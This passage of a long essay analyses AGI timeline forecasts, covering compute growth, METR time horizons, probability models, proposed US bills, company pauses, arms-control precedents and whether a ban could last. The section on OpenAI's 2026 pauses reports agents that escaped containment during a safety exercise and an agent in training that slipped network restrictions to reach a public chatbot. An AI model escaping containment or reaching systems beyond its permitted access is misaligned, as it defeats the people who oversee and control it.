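The model's equations leave out both human and AI researchers. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without extra chips. The paper acknowledges this and also tests a version that includes human staff. In that version, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

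AI systems that do research could change that result much more. If they made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same version implies that halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about 28 percent. The 2033 forecast therefore depends heavily on AI not taking over much of the research before then.

### The faster pace of 2026

A year later the horizon was growing much faster than the old trend. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

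If Whitfill's equations explained this acceleration, the growth rate of compute would have had to nearly double as well. Fourfold annual growth would have become almost 15-fold:

4^(7/3.6) ≈ 14.8

Epoch AI's estimates of spending and performance per dollar imply that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing 4.5-fold to sixfold a year. Even sixfold growth would have shortened the doubling time only from 7 months to about 5.4 months.

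Better methods could account for the rest, but they would have to improve implausibly fast. With γ at 0.45 and training compute growing fivefold a year, methods would have to improve about 32-fold a year for the horizon to grow tenfold a year. The highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year.

A more likely explanation is that γ has risen for the kind of task METR uses. Developers now apply a lot of reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Part of the gain may also be impossible to repeat, because a developer that has raised reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1 to 50 percent cannot raise it fiftyfold again.

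Help from AI could also offset slower growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has made Anthropic's research about twice as fast without a shortage of compute getting in the way, and that this rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck. Whitfill's main equations are based on such a view. But Davidson thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, and that some of the best methods may work only in ever larger training runs.

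The equations therefore do not fully explain progress in 2025 and 2026. Less compute would still slow progress, because it means smaller training runs and fewer experiments, but the size of the slowdown is now much less certain than the original forecast suggests.

### From 27 hours to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. To get from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 2,000, AI needs

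log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

At 3.6 months each, this takes 22 months, and at half that pace it takes 45. The table also includes a case in which training compute grows half as fast but methods keep improving as fast as before, with γ at 0.45.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace continues | 3.6 months | 22 months | September 2028 |
| Compute growth halves, methods unaffected | 4.3 months | 27 months | February 2029 |
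| Compute growth halves, methods slow in proportion | 7.2 months | 45 months | August 2030 |

The same slowdown causes a delay of five months or almost two years, depending on how much improvements in methods rely on compute. The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If the pace halves only after a year, AI will already have made more than half of the doublings, and completing them all will take about 33 months in total.

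Errors in the horizon itself matter relatively little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that mistakes in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. It would change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the reanalysis could not test.

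Equal steps on the time-horizon chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This cannot explain the progress since March 2025, because the best horizon was already above 30 minutes by then. Nobody yet knows how hard the steps between 27 hours and 2,000 hours will be.

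Long tasks are difficult to measure. In March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take people. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November are close to the January prediction, although the tasks had changed in between.

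### Why a long time horizon is not AGI

A system with a 2,000-hour horizon might not be able to do a job for a year. It would fail half the time on tasks of that length, and its horizon is weak evidence of how well it would do on work that can't be marked automatically. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

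An employer usually needs more than 50 percent reliability. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P = 0.5^(t/H)

A model with a horizon of 27 hours completes tasks of that length half the time. If its failures were spread evenly over working time, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of almost nine hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real failures are less even, since a model fails at some short tasks every time, but high reliability always requires shorter tasks.

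Real work may be far harder for AI than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research. At 80 percent success, the horizons estimated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, AI's performance on real work would be about a year and a half behind the chart. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, which would mean the gap is widening.

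Even for programming, nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

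### Compute anchors

Before METR's chart, the most influential forecasts were based on direct estimates of how much compute AGI would take. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated this by comparison with biology, then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute. Her comparisons, called anchors, ranged from the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP, to the computation in all of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.

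Cotra's median date was around 2050. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that compute and methods then improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and that versions of Cotra's model with newer data give dates around 2030. They praise such models for stating their assumptions openly, but point out that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the date by decades.

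Slower growth in compute makes this problem worse. The time until training runs are large enough is

years = log(compute needed / compute today) / log(yearly growth factor)

Slower growth in computing power delays AGI and makes its arrival date harder to predict. If the compute needed is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude, the date is uncertain by about 14 years when compute grows fivefold a year, and by about 25 years when it grows 2.5-fold a year.

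### Multiplying ten conditions

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer took a different approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten conditions for AI to take over nearly all human work by 2043, and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
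| Running it costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

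The probabilities of all the conditions multiply to 0.4 percent. This method makes a forecaster consider obstacles that a trend line leaves out. The last five probabilities multiply to 38 percent, so even someone who was certain of the technology and the factories would have to put the chance of success at 38 percent.

The main objection to multiplying the probabilities is that the conditions are correlated. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and each of ten conditions has a 95 percent chance of holding if it is easy and a 25 percent chance if it is hard. Each condition then has a 60 percent chance overall, and multiplying the ten together gives 0.6 percent. But the true chance that all ten hold is about 30 percent, because they tend to hold together if AGI is easy.

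Sanders and Allyn-Feuer can reply that their probabilities already take the earlier conditions into account. That is the right procedure, but it is very hard to follow. To estimate the fifth condition, forecasters have to imagine a world with cheap, fast-learning AGI and capable robots, and judge how eagerly people there would build chip factories. Forecasters who picture today's world will give numbers that are too low, and the errors multiply when the probabilities are multiplied together.

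Some of the numbers also look dated. The 16 percent for the cost condition seems too low now that GPT-6 Astra can solve research problems in physics for less than $3 each. Raising it to 80 percent and removing the condition about robots, which AGI in the purely cognitive sense does not need, increases the result to about 3 percent. That is still low, but changing just two of the ten conditions has made it eight times the original figure. The estimate also stops at 2043, so it does not cover the chance that AGI will come later.

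### Surveys and prediction platforms

In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median date had been 2060. But the 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two milestones sound almost the same, so the 69-year difference suggests that many answers were not firm beliefs.

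Experts have also underestimated how soon some advances would come. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came the following year.

Forecasts on prediction platforms change faster. The median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its forecasters have a good record on short-term questions, but they may not be as accurate about an event with no precedent. The site also has to define AGI in a way that someone can check, and its definition is easier to meet than most.

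Surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, which Sarma and colleagues find significant. Because the people behind all three react to the same new AI models, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The review also finds that nobody has independently tested the influential models of AI progress, and that no forecast of AGI has yet come true or failed in a way that would show which method works best.

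The review mostly assumes that investment and scaling will continue, though perhaps at varying rates. It mentions that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit or regulation could bring another AI "winter", but does not develop that scenario in detail. Its own advice to make forecasts conditional would help fill this gap. A forecast such as "AGI by 2035 if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and by 2045 if it grows twofold" is far more useful than a single date.

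### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75 percent. They also expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold progress back.

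By April the group was forecasting earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to 4. Another was a judgement that automated programming requires a horizon of one year at 80 percent success, not three years. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

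The forecast dates changed again in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

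The group reaches these dates by extending several trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic and how much staff say AI helps them. Simple extrapolation gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated futures in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the speedup the group thinks METR's assessment implies.

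In August, even the group's most aggressive version of that model gave such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November. Either the model was badly wrong, which is a reason to distrust its new dates, or METR overestimated the speed-up, which would remove the main support for those dates. Most of the evidence also comes from one company.

Slower growth in compute around 2030 will come too late to matter if the group is right, but it could matter a great deal if AI research turns out to be harder to automate than it looks now.

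### Opinions in November 2026

Other well-informed people disagree widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

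In a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His warning is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but it makes sense only if AI could become extremely capable very soon.

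AI's results in mathematics are a good reason to expect fast progress wherever a computer can check the answers, but a weaker reason to expect it at the tasks on which METR's staff found the models' work useless. Much of the difference between forecasts of 2030 and 2040 probably comes from how much weight forecasters give each kind of evidence.

### Why the yearly chance may fall

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so each increase has some chance of being enough. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year therefore depends on how much effective compute grows that year. When growth slows, developers take longer to reach levels they haven't tried.

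Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that AGI will arrive within the next ten powers of ten of effective compute, and that it is equally likely to arrive at any point in that range. The other 15 percent is the chance that it never arrives, perhaps because an essential idea is missing. While effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises by about 1.2 powers of ten annually, so each year adds 10 percentage points to the probability that AGI has arrived. If training compute stops growing in 2030 but methods keep improving threefold a year, each later year adds only 4 points.

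Methods might not keep up that pace without more compute. The last row of the table assumes that after 2030 each year's progress, in powers of ten, is 20 percent smaller than the year before:

| Growth of effective compute | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | Ever | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold a year throughout | 40% | 85% | 85% | 15% |
| 15-fold until 2030, then threefold | 40% | 80% | 85% | 15% |
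| 15-fold until 2030, then shrinking gains | 40% | 58% | 60% | 40% |

The percentages are illustrative, but they show two different effects of a slowdown. Slower but steady progress delays AGI without changing the chance that it never arrives. If progress keeps shrinking, however, it covers only part of the range no matter how long people continue, which raises that chance.

If the years of fast growth pass without AGI, that is also evidence. In the second row, someone who reaches the end of 2030 without AGI should raise the chance of "never" from 15 to 25 percent, because the 40 points given to AGI by that date are ruled out and "never" holds 15 of the remaining 60. A forecaster can therefore consistently think that AGI is likely by the early 2030s and that, if it has not come by then, it may take a very long time.

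### How to state the chance of "never"

Many forecasts hide this possibility because they give only a date. A clear forecast separates two questions:

P(AGI by year t) = s × G(t)

Here s is the probability that AGI ever arrives, and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by year t if it arrives at all. Suppose s is 80 percent and G(2040) is 50 percent. The forecaster might say "my median is 2040", but the chance of AGI by 2040 is only 40 percent. That chance reaches 50 percent later, when G reaches 62.5 percent. If s is below 50 percent, the chance never reaches 50 percent, although G still has a median.

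Forecasters should also state their assumptions. The researchers whose median forecast was 2047 were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both forecasts therefore exclude some of Chalmers's defeaters, so neither gives the overall chance that AGI never arrives. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90 percent chance of eventually arriving if research continues, and that there is a 15 percent chance something ends the research first, should put the overall chance of AGI at about 77 percent and the chance of "never" at about 23 percent.

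"Never" is also different from "not this century". A forecaster who gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2100 should say how much of the remaining 30 percent is for later centuries and how much is for never. This split hardly matters for planning, but the claim that AGI is inevitable depends entirely on it.

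## Bans, pauses, wars and other events that could stop the research

Most forecasts of AGI assume that research will continue. A war, a pandemic or a financial crash could interrupt it. People could also decide to stop it, which Chalmers considered the most likely kind of obstacle. A ten-year delay would not refute the claim that AGI is inevitable, so the main question is whether any of these events could end the research permanently.

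### Bills before Congress

Despite its name, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also ban AGI. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the ban would cover any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote rules, and would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

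The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI has already arrived should therefore expect the bill to require destroying models that people use today.

The bill is not law. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, dated September 3, although MeriTalk reported that he introduced it that day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that its support was unclear because its sponsors had not yet released the full text. In March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. The Senate referred it to a committee.

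The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on November 19, and it is still a discussion draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of progress and with AI that improves itself. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computing power. The Center could also require so much human oversight that fully automated AI research would be illegal.

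The draft doesn't set any of these limits itself, so its effect would depend on who ran the regulator. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would become 32 times as long in that period.

Two rival bills, neither yet law, would slow research less. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a company could still build an AGI and use it internally. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government can also act without a new law. According to LawAI, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable using legally questionable powers that were never designed for such systems.

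### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal has no legal force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It would probably allow AGI, since it restricts only how far AI may exceed human ability.

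Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

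In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity reflects only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

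In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, among open-weight models, those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If this holds for the leading companies, a two-year limit would set them back about one year. It may not hold, because companies would put much more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the main way left to improve.

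Companies might also make up some of the lost time later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit applied, and that a company could use them all at once when it ended. Companies could also cheat, for example by making a model give the letter Z a probability of zero. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the limit, with outside auditors, because even a temporary delay gives people time to work on safety. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

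Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI's capabilities. The limit would cover reinforcement learning and experiments, but companies could try to pass off capabilities work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that covers too much to one that covers too little.

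### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own research twice in 2026. The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff must pause a run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a safety alert is false.

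The second pause began after September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed the gap was fixed and attacked its own system to look for other weaknesses. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

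Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, less than a quarter of the time AI's time horizon now takes to double. They covered only part of OpenAI's work, and no other company had to join. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the two companies' position as "neither is stopping".

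The pauses count against the claim that competition makes any unilateral halt impossible, since OpenAI stopped its most important work at what it called "a real competitive cost". But a company can stop for 11 days to repair a fault much more easily than it can stop for ten years.

### When restraint has held and when it has failed

Vinge argued that a country that forbids AI only ensures that someone else gets it first. The same reasoning applies to other tempting technologies, but countries have restrained the development of some of them.

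In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and to build almost no new ones for ten years. Cheating was risky because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. But the navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty didn't limit their numbers. AI companies might similarly turn to reinforcement learning if a treaty left it unrestricted. A second treaty extended the battleship pause in 1930, but Japan left the system at the end of 1936 and a new arms race began.

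Restraint has lasted longer with human cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and 30 years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Many countries forbid it, but it also brings little profit and no military power. One person can easily break such a rule, as happened with a related technology in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

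The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. The treaty did not require routine inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Ease of detection | Reward for cheating | Result |
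|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Five navies | Easy | Large | Held for about 14 years |
| Human cloning | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Small | Has held for 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | Very hard | Large, in Soviet eyes | Failed within a few years |
| The largest AI training runs | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Fairly easy | Enormous | Untested |
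| Research on AI methods | Thousands of groups | Very hard | Enormous | Untested |

The largest training runs are hard to hide, as battleships were, because they need hundreds of megawatts of power and chips from a handful of manufacturers, and satellites can photograph the buildings. Research on methods is easier to hide, like the work in the Soviet laboratories, because a few people with ordinary computers can do part of it.

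### Falling costs and China's position

A limit on large training runs would get harder to enforce as training got cheaper. If methods improve a-fold each year and a dollar buys h times as much computing power, the time until a model that now costs $1 billion to train costs $1 million is

years = ln(1,000) / ln(a × h)

If methods improve threefold a year and performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, this takes about 4.6 years. At slower rates of 1.5-fold and 30 percent, it takes about ten. A limit on the size of training runs would have to fall just as fast, and inspectors would eventually have to watch thousands of small data centres instead of a few dozen large ones. To avoid this, governments would have to stop progress in chips and methods too.

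For now, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most large training runs, since the two countries have nearly all the world's specialised AI cloud capacity. Some leaders of American companies say they would accept one. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. If they mean it, they are racing because they cannot trust their rivals to stop, and a treaty with reliable inspections could persuade them to pause.

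China's government has called for international cooperation on AI governance, and it requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public. It also wants AI in use throughout the economy by 2030. American controls on chip exports make an agreement to limit AI research harder to reach, because China could see a limit on computing power as another attempt to keep it behind. The United States would worry about losing its lead if it stopped and China secretly continued. Each side would have to let the other check its chips and data centres. That would be a major concession, but the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar one when they began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988.

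The biggest difference from past cases is the reward for cheating. Five navies could give up battleships because each still had a fleet. A government that expected AGI to give its owner lasting military superiority would have much stronger reasons to cheat and to prevent its rivals from cheating.

### War over Taiwan and wider conflicts

*Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Gettel, 2026) lists geopolitical rivalry among the forces that speed AI up. But a war arising from that rivalry could cut off the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced logic chips and does much of the advanced packaging. A blockade could stop shipments even if every factory survived. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much.

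Existing data centres would keep running, and their servers last about six years. If the war stopped all growth in computing power for five years while manufacturers built factories elsewhere, the delay to AI would depend on how fast methods kept improving. If they kept improving threefold a year, AI would progress at about 41 percent of its previous pace and fall roughly three years behind. If better methods depend entirely on growing computing power, it would fall five years behind.

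Governments might also take over data centres for military work, or spend more on AI than companies had spent. The Second World War sped up the development of computers and nuclear weapons.

A wider war could do far more damage because much of the supply chain has no substitute. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the worst case, a nuclear war could destroy the societies that pay for research. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and that more than 5 billion people could starve.

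### Pandemics and financial crashes

The COVID-19 pandemic hardly slowed AI. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. Worldwide chip sales rose about 7 percent that year and 26 percent the next, as people working from home bought computers. A much deadlier pandemic could close chip factories, which depend on specialists who would take years to replace.

A financial crash would reduce spending on new chips. After the dot-com bubble burst, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and did not return to their 2000 level until 2004. But even if spending on AI chips fell by a similar amount, companies would add about as much computing power as the year before, because each dollar buys more of it every year. A crash would also bankrupt some developers, but others could buy their chips cheaply.

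*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* implies a 40 percent chance that war, a pandemic or a severe depression derails progress by 2043. But people could resume the research after most such disasters.

### What it would take to prevent AGI permanently

Human extinction would prevent AGI if it happened first. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimated a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, estimated 1 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.08 and 0.013 percent a year. These figures overstate the chance that extinction would prevent AGI, because both groups considered AI the most likely cause, and an AI able to wipe out humanity might well already be an AGI.

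In the simple model of Bostrom's two conditions, AGI had an 86 percent chance of ever arriving. If only extinction could end the research, that chance would rise to about 91 percent using the experts' estimate of extinction risk, and to about 94 percent using the superforecasters'. Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether AGI is achievable at all.

A collapse that left survivors would prevent human-like AI only if it lasted indefinitely. Computers all over the world hold copies of the published methods and the weights of many models. Survivors might be unable to make chips for centuries, but research could eventually resume unless they lost both the knowledge and the ability to rediscover it. Losing both seems unlikely while any large society remains.

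A ban could prevent AGI without a catastrophe, but it would have to survive every change of government and every rivalry between powerful states. If it had a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, the chance that it lasted a century would be

0.98^100 ≈ 13 percent

and the chance that it lasted for ever would be zero. A ban could be permanent only if it became steadily more secure. If the yearly chance of breakdown started at 2 percent and halved every ten years, the ban would have about a 74 percent chance of never failing.

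A ban on AGI could last if people came to regard building it as unthinkable, or if inspectors became very good at finding hidden projects. Cheaper computing and better methods would make a ban harder to enforce. A lasting ban would therefore have to control chips and research as well as large training runs, in every country that could build an AGI. None of the American bills would do this alone, though the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make a worldwide ban the goal of American policy.
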